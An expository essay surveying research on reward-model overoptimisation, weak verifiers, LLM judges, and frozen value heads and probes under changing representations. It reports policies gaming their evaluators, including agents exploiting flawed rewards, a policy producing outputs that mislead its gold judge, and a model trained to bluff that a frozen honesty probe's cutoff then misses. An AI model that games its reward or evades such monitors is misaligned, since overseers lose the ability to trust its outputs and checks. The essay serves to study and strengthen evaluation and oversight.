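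A commenter on the essay objected that optimal decisions under any utility function are coherent, however odd the function. For instance, if the function collapsed into one over the agent's raw sensor readings, the agent could pursue those readings consistently, as AIXI would with a suitable reward. The commenter allowed that some functions might be so discontinuous that behaviour under them became erratic, but didn't think this had to happen. The essay argues against coherence theorems in general, on the grounds that a fully consistent utility function over a complex world takes too much computation and real agents can do without one. This counts against the claim that every capable agent must have such a function, but it is less effective against the commenter's objection, which concerns an agent that already has a fixed function and optimises it well.

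For learned evaluators, the answer probably depends on the kind of failure. A frozen reward model is a single fixed function, so a policy trained against it has a stable target. If the reward model scores every proof as if it were valid and ranks proofs by clarity alone, the policy will learn to write clear proofs whether or not they are sound. This looks like coherent pursuit of a goal other than the intended one. Errors on particular inputs may have less in common with one another. If an odd phrase scores well on one prompt and a repeated symbol on another, the policy's behaviour could look like noise even though it is close to optimal for the score.

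The case for incoherence is strongest when the score is undefined, because then the target can change while the world stays the same. The agent in the paperclip example would make paperclips until its network reordered the state, and then it would make staples. If the reordering continued, it might not pursue either for long.

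## Experiments that train a policy against a frozen evaluator

To observe overoptimisation, researchers need a true score that the policy never trains on. They can use the game's own points for a video game, or a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true score of written text. They train the policy against a frozen evaluator, record both the evaluator's score and this *gold standard*, and look for the point where the two diverge.

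A gap between the two curves shows that the evaluator has failed, but not how. Refitting only its last layer would help show whether it misjudged an input or lacked a distinction it needed, but none of the experiments below did this. Several did vary the evaluator's size or the amount of its training data, which gives a rougher test. If more data of the same kind fixes the error, the evaluator had probably misjudged the input for lack of examples. If only a more capable evaluator fixes it, a distinction was probably missing. The test is rougher because more data can also add distinctions.

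### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues normally gathered comparisons throughout training. In one variation they gathered them all at the beginning, before the agent had learned to play, and the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same volley could go on indefinitely. The normal version used the same kind of network and scored nearly as well as an agent trained on the real score. Since the main difference was when the comparisons were made, it seems the predictor had enough capacity but predicted reward poorly for kinds of play that were rare in its early data.

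Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen reward models more directly. They first trained agents on nine games while the reward model kept learning from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made each comparison by picking the clip that had earned more points. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it.

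Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents with finished, frozen reward models and compared them with agents whose reward models were still learning. The agents with frozen reward models did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the new agent found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, and the predicted reward rose steeply as the game score collapsed. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily when the reward model kept learning, but the researchers found persistent failures only with frozen reward models.

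The new agents were no more capable by design than the old ones, and each frozen reward model had already been used to train one agent to a good score. A policy can therefore exploit a frozen evaluator without outgrowing it, if it reaches behaviour that earlier agents had not explored enough for annotators to correct. In ordinary training, annotators could correct the reward model by labelling the new behaviour as bad. They would not need a larger model, which again suggests that the original one had misjudged an input.

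Some of the reward models' blind spots were harmless. In Q\*bert, the player scores by hopping across tiles. A reward model trained on human comparisons could not distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a short clip, while one trained on the program's comparisons could. The network was therefore able to learn the distinction, but did not learn it from the human labels. Over 1,000 steps, though, both models' rewards matched the true score well.

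### Gold and proxy reward models for text

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the method to language models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used either PPO or best-of-*n* sampling to optimise a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a frozen proxy.

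They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence follows from *n* alone and equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Two formulas described the gold score, with the starting policy set at zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α mostly determines the early gain, and β mostly determines how soon that gain turns into a loss. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing the best of about 24 million would be no better than taking the first response, although the proxy would score the chosen response far higher.

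Gao and colleagues found the formulas by experiment, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Random error explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Let the proxy score be the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Among responses with proxy score *s*, the expected quality is

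$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If noise and quality vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality, so the gold score lags behind the proxy but never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, which would be a misjudged input. Gao and colleagues also mention that a proxy may not depend on some relevant feature at all, which could be a missing distinction. Both would contribute to β.

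Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training a proxy on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training it four times on the same comparisons left the score unchanged.

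These results point to misjudged inputs, since new examples helped a proxy of fixed size. But larger proxies trained on the same data also did better. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and data. If so, data can partly substitute for size, and the two failures cannot be told apart from the curves alone. A KL penalty did not change the relationship between divergence and gold score. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

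### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of data more precisely. Their gold-standard model had 70 billion parameters and their proxy models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could produce. This peak grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of log *M*. On that curve, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

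For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A formula in log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to √*M* or *M* fitted much worse, at 80.3% and 57.1%.

A simple mathematical model predicts this slow growth. It treats responses as separate items whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

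$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM*. The best of *N* normal draws lies about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average, which gives the second limit when *N* = 2*pM*. The first limit reflects how far the policy may move from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because permitting less wastes information and permitting more risks overoptimisation.

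This model has no neural network, and its evaluator can distinguish between all responses. It lacks information only about responses that nobody has compared. Since a lack of comparisons alone can make improvement with more data slow, slow improvement is weak evidence that an evaluator can't make some distinction. The experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so unlike in ordinary training, no policy learned anything new.

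The gold score can rise and then fall without a separate evaluator. Direct alignment methods train the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them well, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A rise and fall in the gold score therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy has outgrown a separate evaluator. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so limited capacity may still make overoptimization worse.

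### A process reward model for an agent

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) found the same pattern in tasks with many steps. The agent played ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy and the process reward model both started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The process reward model learned from rollouts (complete attempts at a task) to estimate, after each action, how likely the agent was to succeed.

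With a process reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the policy's success rate peaked at 82%, began to fall after 400 training steps, and eventually reached 70%. The process reward on validation tasks rose throughout.

This evaluator could also go wrong because its estimates, like a value head's predictions, described the policy that had produced the rollouts and became outdated as training continued. But outdated estimates alone should not have made the agent worse. A standard reinforcement learning theorem guarantees that if the old estimates are exact, a policy that favours higher-valued actions in every situation will do at least as well as the old policy. The agent's decline therefore suggests that the estimates were wrong even for the old policy.

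Choudhury suspected that there were too few rollouts and also trained process reward models on 70,000 of them. The paper doesn't directly compare how the two runs declined. It reports 73.9% success for the first policy from the larger set, which is below the smaller run's peak, so these figures don't show that more data fixed the error.

Another experiment gives some indirect support. With 10,000 rollouts, one policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then blended in value estimates based on 70,000 rollouts from an existing agent, and the success rate rose steadily to 82%. The extra data probably helped, but the blend also changed what the evaluator was estimating.

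Choudhury also trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, to see whether an ensemble could detect the problem. All their scores kept rising. Unrelated random errors would have tended to cancel out, so the models probably shared a mistake, which could have come from gaps common to all the rollouts or from a limitation of the base model. A misjudged input is the more likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out a missing distinction.

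### Changing the ability of the policy

Gao and colleagues briefly tested whether a more capable policy exploits the errors of the same frozen evaluator more, as expected if policies outgrow their evaluators. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a better gold score and gained less from training. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

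Gao and colleagues ran their main test with a proxy of 12 million parameters, far smaller than either policy. They got similar results with a proxy of 3 billion parameters, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. If relative size were decisive, one would expect the two policies to behave differently with the larger proxy. Still, two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also warn that their formulas might not hold if policies became capable enough to manipulate their evaluators.

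Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a much stronger effect of ability. They built nine flawed reward functions for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agent's network by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases, larger agents got lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour.

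In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten the average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway with only a slight delay to the traffic. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which gave a higher average speed. For example, suppose ten cars are on the highway, an eleventh is waiting, and merging would slow all eleven to 18 metres per second. If the eleventh car instead stays on the ramp and never completes its commute, the others can drive at 20, and the average speed is about 18.2.

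Pan and colleagues sort their flawed rewards into three types:

| Type of flaw | Meaning | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same goal, such as speed for commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Misweighting | The reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong importance | 4 | 1 | 1 |
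| Scope | The reward measures the right thing in too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Ontological" here describes something closer to a missing distinction in the reward. De Blanc used the word for a different problem, in which an agent replaces the model of the world to which its goal referred. A reward based only on average speed gives the same score to two traffic patterns with the same average but different commuting times. One of the COVID rewards left out political cost, so it could not penalise larger agents for imposing restrictions before the public saw signs of an outbreak. Misweighting resembles an error in a reward model's head, since the information is present but counts for too much or too little.

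The two sets of results are compatible if some errors take more skill to exploit than others. A learned reward model for text may have many small errors that a policy can exploit by changing a few words or adding a paragraph, and the smaller policy can find these as well as the larger one. Stopping a car at the right place to speed up the rest of the traffic takes more skill. An agent that cannot do this cannot exploit that error, so its true reward may improve with ability until it can. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

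The designs also differed in how well they could reveal a sudden change. Gao and colleagues compared policies that differed in size by only a factor of five, at equal KL divergence. Pan and colleagues covered a far wider range and compared agents after training. Their rewards were also handwritten, so their results show how a missing distinction can affect an increasingly capable agent, but not how often learned evaluators miss such distinctions.

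In Riverraid, greater ability helped even under one flawed reward, which encouraged the agent to stay alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents generally flew better, survived longer and earned more real points by passing checkpoints.

### Verifiers weaker than the models they grade

Later work studies evaluators that have to grade more capable models. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent mathematics competition problems and solutions from three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as correct only if it was properly justified and did not depend on an earlier mistake.

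Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 verifiers on the same steps. Their main measures, balanced accuracy and balanced F1, combine the share of correct steps that a verifier accepts with the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy (%) | Balanced F1 (%) |
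|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.3 | 18.4 |

Weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The two scores for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the incorrect ones.

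An evaluator's reliability can depend on what it grades. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older test with mostly easier problems and solutions from weaker models, but 37.3 on the newer Hard2Verify. One would expect such a drop if a policy improved beyond a frozen verifier. However, Hard2Verify also has harder problems and many more open-ended ones, so the drop isn't due only to the ability of the models that wrote the solutions.

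A verifier that accepts too much limits what a policy can gain from it. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, work out the limit for best-of-*n* sampling with a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Let *p* be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct and *a* the share of incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, the chance that the selected solution is correct approaches

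$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}$$

as *n* grows. Suppose that 30% of a policy's proofs are sound. If the verifier accepts 90% of the flawed ones, the limit is about 32%, so even unlimited sampling hardly helps. If it accepts only 20% of them, the limit is 68%. Rejecting some sound proofs does less harm. As long as the verifier accepts no flawed ones, the chance of picking a sound proof still approaches 100%, only more slowly.

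The weak verifiers may be unable to represent the errors they miss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation for evaluator failures in general. It describes an evaluator as a lossy compression of what people want, which can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. But an evaluator can represent the difference between two inputs and still score them equally, so this explanation covers both evaluators that can't represent a distinction and those that represent it but misjudge the inputs.

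Agrawal and colleagues found evidence that a popular type of process reward model misjudges some inputs. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human labels for mathematical reasoning, 73.1% of the steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps. A model trained on such data can lower its average error by accepting doubtful steps. One model with 7 billion parameters recognised 95% of correct steps on a standard test but only 31% of incorrect ones.

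Changing the training, without collecting new human labels, reduced the share of incorrect steps that the model accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. The new training paired correct and incorrect next steps after the same partial solution and taught the model to score the correct one higher. It also included harder pairs, made by taking a later step from a solution and presenting it too early. Much of the error therefore came from how the model had used its data, not from a lack of capacity. The cause of the remaining 47.1% is unclear. On Hard2Verify, by contrast, the more capable general models did much better without any training on the benchmark, which suggests that the weaker ones lacked at least some of the necessary distinctions.

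### Reasoning judges and the limits of a gold standard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains against a judge, which a static test doesn't show. They used general instructions, where no program can check the answer. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores, then froze these models and used them as judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

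Every policy trained against a judge that gave a score immediately eventually overoptimised. Most reached the judge's top score as the gold score fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and produced a higher peak gold score, much as larger proxies did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but none prevented the fall. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge solved the problem.

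Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. The best of them had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge, and after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps those scores began to rise much faster.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
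| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| The same with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The second and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on ordinary responses, but training policies against them had opposite results. Agreement on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will remain once a policy searches for its errors. Training against judges that had been taught to reason at greater length also led to higher gold scores. By the rough test of data against capability, the simpler judges may have been unable to make some distinctions. But the reasoning judges also had richer training data, which included the gold judge's reasoning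 as well as its scores.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of the best-scoring policies and found that it had scored well by learning to produce outputs that misled the gold judge as well. Changing the gold judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. The policy, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. In creative writing, it beat the benchmark's baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

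In this experiment, a small policy defeated a judge with 15 times as many parameters, so it had not outgrown the judge in any general sense. Human readers easily saw the problem, and a model as capable as the gold judge could probably represent it too. It is therefore more plausible that the judge misjudged the input, though nobody examined its internal states to check. The smaller judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards.

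The same risk applies to every experiment that uses a model as the gold standard. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold and proxy reward models shared an architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Such an experiment can detect only errors the two models don't share. If a policy exploits an error common to both, both scores rise and the training looks like a success.

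## Measurements inside networks: value heads and probes when the representation changes

The reward models and judges in those experiments took text as input. De Blanc's problem applies more literally to a value head on the policy's own network, because the head's weights were fitted to the network's internal states before the network changed. The same is true of a *probe*, a small classifier, often linear, that researchers fit to a network's activations to detect some property, such as whether a request is harmful.

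### A frozen head on a changing network

If *h* is the hidden state, a linear value head computes

$$V = w \cdot h + b$$

Suppose *h* has two dimensions, *w* is (1, 0) and *b* is zero. A promising state with *h* = (1, 0) scores 1, and a hopeless one with *h* = (0, 1) scores 0. Further training swaps the two dimensions. The promising state is now at (0, 1), so the frozen head gives it 0 and gives the hopeless one 1. The network still separates the two states as well as before, and refitting *w* to (0, 1) restores both scores.

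This repair needs no new labels if someone knows how the states moved. If training has taken every state from *h* to *Rh*, where *R* is a rotation or reflection, then (*Rw*)·(*Rh*) = *w*·*h*, so a head with weights *Rw* gives every state its old score. The inverse of *R* maps the new states back to the old ones, and so corresponds to de Blanc's φ.

Partial changes do less damage. If the direction that separates good states from bad ones turns by an angle θ, the frozen head keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30° and zero at 90°. Movement at right angles to the head's weight vector *w* doesn't change the score. If all the states shift by the same vector, their scores all change by the same amount, so their order stays the same, but a fixed cutoff between good and bad may be in the wrong place.

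Now suppose the network gains a third dimension, which it uses to tell sound proofs from flawed ones. A sound proof is at (0, 1, 1) and a flawed one at (0, 1, 0). The old head, carried over as (0, 1, 0), scores both 1. It is missing this distinction, and no translation can supply the third weight, because the old goal didn't specify a value for that dimension. Somebody has to label proofs and refit the head. The network already represents the information needed to do this, whereas a separate reward model might first need a richer representation.

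### Why value heads rarely go stale

PPO refits its value head after every batch, so the example describes what would happen if the refitting stopped. The correct values would still change as the policy changed, even if the hidden states stayed the same. Mapping new hidden states to old ones would fix errors caused by changes in those states but not errors caused by outdated values, so an outdated value head isn't by itself evidence of a changed ontology.

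*$V_0$* (2026) describes a "coupling dilemma", in which the value model must be trained continually to keep up with the policy, and this takes a lot of computation and memory. Its own value model takes information about the policy's current ability as part of its input, so it can adjust without any change to its weights. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead alternates between updating the policy and updating a critic that writes out its reasoning before predicting a value. Each iteration takes about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

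The same paper found that GPT-5 predicted values poorly when it had too little information about the policy it was evaluating. GPT-5 could presumably draw more distinctions than that policy, but a richer ontology doesn't make up for the missing information, because a value depends on what the particular policy will do next.

Many language-model pipelines avoid the problem because they have no critic. Besta and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity largely to the memory it saves, though they note that a learned critic assigns credit to individual tokens more faithfully and that some reasoning systems have returned to PPO. The most literal form of an ontological crisis therefore threatens the critic, which developers either keep refitting or leave out.

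### Actors and critics need different distinctions

Before calling a mismatch between policy and evaluator a failure, it helps to know how much they differ when training goes well. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many levels each. In some agents the policy (the actor) and the critic shared a representation, and in others each had its own. They measured the information in each representation with *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For PPO, separating the two networks changed these amounts as follows:

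| Information about | Policy's representation | Critic's representation |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The paper explains the pattern with an example in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The policy needs information only about whether the current part is defective. The critic has to predict all future reward, so it needs the number of parts left. The most compact representation that allows perfect value predictions doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action.

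Learning separate representations for the policy and its evaluator seems to help. A PPO agent that did this outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so some difference between how a policy and its evaluator represent the world is normal.

The policy's representation gained 37% more information about value even though it no longer shared weights with the critic. Garcin and colleagues found that the policy's observations now contained more of this information, while the share it extracted had hardly changed. The critic's estimates had steered the policy towards situations informative for the critic's own task, which generally made performance worse. An evaluator can therefore influence which distinctions a policy has the chance to learn.

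A representation can also change for the worse. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) studied PPO agents, including some that played the Atari game Phoenix, whose representations collapsed during training. Their policies lost much of their ability to distinguish between states and act differently in them. PPO is designed to limit how far each update moves the policy, but this limit also failed around the collapse, and the agents could not recover. A frozen head on such a network might well produce nonsense, but because of the collapse, not because the policy had outgrown the head.

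### Old probes on new checkpoints

Probes allow a cleaner test of a frozen head than critics do, because the correct answer can stay the same while the representation changes. Whether a request is harmful, for example, doesn't depend on which model receives it. A researcher can fit a probe to one model, apply it unchanged to a successor, and see how much accuracy it loses. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

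Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models. The prompts came from XSTest, a test set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Each base model had two successors. One was an instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a reasoning model *distilled* from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that its developers had trained the base model on text written by the stronger one. The results for the distilled models were:

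| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC of the same probe on the distilled model | AUC of a probe refitted to the distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

The last column shows how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned. By the cosine rule, the old probes should have kept 82% to 86% of a refitted probe's separation between the classes. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar angles. The old probes did about as well on the chat models as on the base models, or better.

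So a large change in the representation did little harm to the frozen probes. Refitting them raised AUC by at most 0.033. Their default cutoff was less reliable. It wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of a second set of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

Neither kind of successor had gone through reinforcement learning alone. Tsatsos examined some checkpoints that had, but their activations were almost identical to the base models', with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after the representation changes. If reinforcement learning typically changed activations this little, there would be little to make a frozen head fail. But *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports substantial change after GRPO. The directions that separated reasoning from factual recall differed before and after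 training, and the rest of the representation also shifted. Probes refitted to the trained model were still nearly perfect, so the distinction had survived but moved, like the swapped dimensions in the example above.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and kept it frozen throughout. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and deliberately rewarded it for answering "derivable" without a proof. In some runs the model learned to bluff, giving that answer for nearly every puzzle. They then applied the probe to ten of the bluffing models.

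The probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its original cutoff classified 55% to 98% of the underivable statements as derivable. Suppose underivable statements originally scored about −2 and derivable ones about 2, with the cutoff at zero. If training raises the underivable scores to about 1, the probe still ranks the derivable statements higher, but the cutoff now classifies every statement as derivable. In models that stayed honest or became honest again, the old cutoff remained 91% to 99.6% accurate.

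Here the policy changed its behaviour but kept the distinction and, as far as the probe shows, did not gain a new one. The frozen head failed in *b*, which a few labelled examples could correct. A system that only compares scores might be unaffected by the change, while a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score would miss most of the cases it was built to catch.

### Maps between networks

If an old head no longer fits a new network, engineers can look for the map *R* instead of collecting labels again. Image search engines have a similar problem when engineers upgrade the network that turns images into vectors, because new queries no longer match the stored vectors. Engineers can train the new network to keep its vectors comparable with the old ones, producing a *backward-compatible embedding*, or they can fit a map between the two networks' vectors after training. *Model stitching*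 uses such a map to pass one network's activations into the later layers of another.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested maps between six language models from four families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. They ran the same 600 unlabelled sentences through both models of a pair. In its simplest form, their preferred method, orthogonal Procrustes, then solves

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \; \sum_i \lVert R\,a_i - b_i \rVert^2$$

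where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence *i*, measured from their averages. The constraint means that *R* can rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. A probe with weights *w* on the first model becomes a probe with weights *Rw* on the second.

This worked well for properties of the prompt. The mapped probes for harmfulness had an AUC of 0.97 on XSTest, against 0.98 for probes fitted directly to the new model. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would give, they kept about 98% of that performance. Mapped probes kept 94% to 99.5% across the main tasks of this kind, and 86% for judging whether statements were true.

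Like de Blanc, Alpman and Altun chose the map by how well it matched the two models, without using any labels from the goal. In these experiments, more flexible maps matched the activations more closely but transferred the probes less well. These maps stretched and shrank different directions by different amounts, which distorted the directions the probes relied on. A close overall fit between two ontologies therefore does not guarantee that a particular goal will carry over.

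The maps also did worse when the correct label depended on the model, as in predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. In transfer, the AUC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and that of a more finely fitted probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This was partly because the models often gave in on different prompts, so some of the old labels were wrong for the new model. A value head would have the same difficulty, because a map of the states can't capture how much better the new policy has become at finishing a proof.

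Using a map to write activations into another network appears to be harder than using it to read them. Alpman and Altun's preliminary experiments in writing activations failed the criteria they had set in advance. A map of this kind also cannot add a distinction. In the three-dimensional example, it would carry the old weights to (0, 1, 0), giving the new dimension no weight.

### When the policy rewrites its own judge

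The probes in these studies only observed the network. A stronger test is to train a policy on the scores of a judge that shares its weights. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, used image generators in which the same network produces images and judges how well they match a prompt. They used these judgments as the reward for training the generator. The judge used the network's current weights in half of the runs and its original weights in the other half, and the generator trained the same way in both.

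Chen and Pan tested whether training had altered the judge itself by having it score the same set of good and bad images, stored in the network's internal format, throughout training. When the judge shared weights with the generator, its AUC fell from 0.812 to 0.630. Because the images were fixed, new inputs can't explain the drop. No gradient passed through the judge, so it changed only as a side effect of training the generator. The result is the nearest measured equivalent of the frozen head whose input has moved, although here the weights that process the image changed, not just the final layer's input.

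The frozen judge, which kept its original weights, had the same AUC of 0.812 throughout, but it still failed. Its scores rose while those of three outside image-rating models fell, and its correlation with these models on the generator's current images dropped from 0.76 to 0.18. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match prompts, the generator lost 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the loss occurred even when the judge didn't change.

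The images that fooled the frozen judge looked ordinary. For example, a white truck became a van, and a cat that should have been looking out of a window turned towards the viewer. Chen and Pan call these errors blind spots, but they did not refit the judge's output on its frozen states. The states could therefore lack the necessary distinctions, or the output could misjudge inputs that the states do distinguish. They also tried updating the judge on new images labelled by the judge itself. Its agreement with the outside models recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

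### Probes on a frozen copy as rewards

Some developers now use probe scores as the reward for training language models. They protect the probe by attaching it to a frozen copy of the original model. The policy writes a text, the copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. One set of probes located doubtful claims. The policy then had to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and other probes estimated whether it had done so properly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded everything directly.

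The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from the model being more careful after its corrections were inserted into the text as it wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Gemini also graded the final results, so its errors could affect both the training and the test, although Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand.

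Prasad and colleagues sampled up to 256 candidate corrections from the original Gemma and selected the best either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade them in words. With 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of its corrections that its written grades did not reflect. This makes an inaccurate grade from a judge weak evidence that the judge's ontology lacks the relevant distinction.

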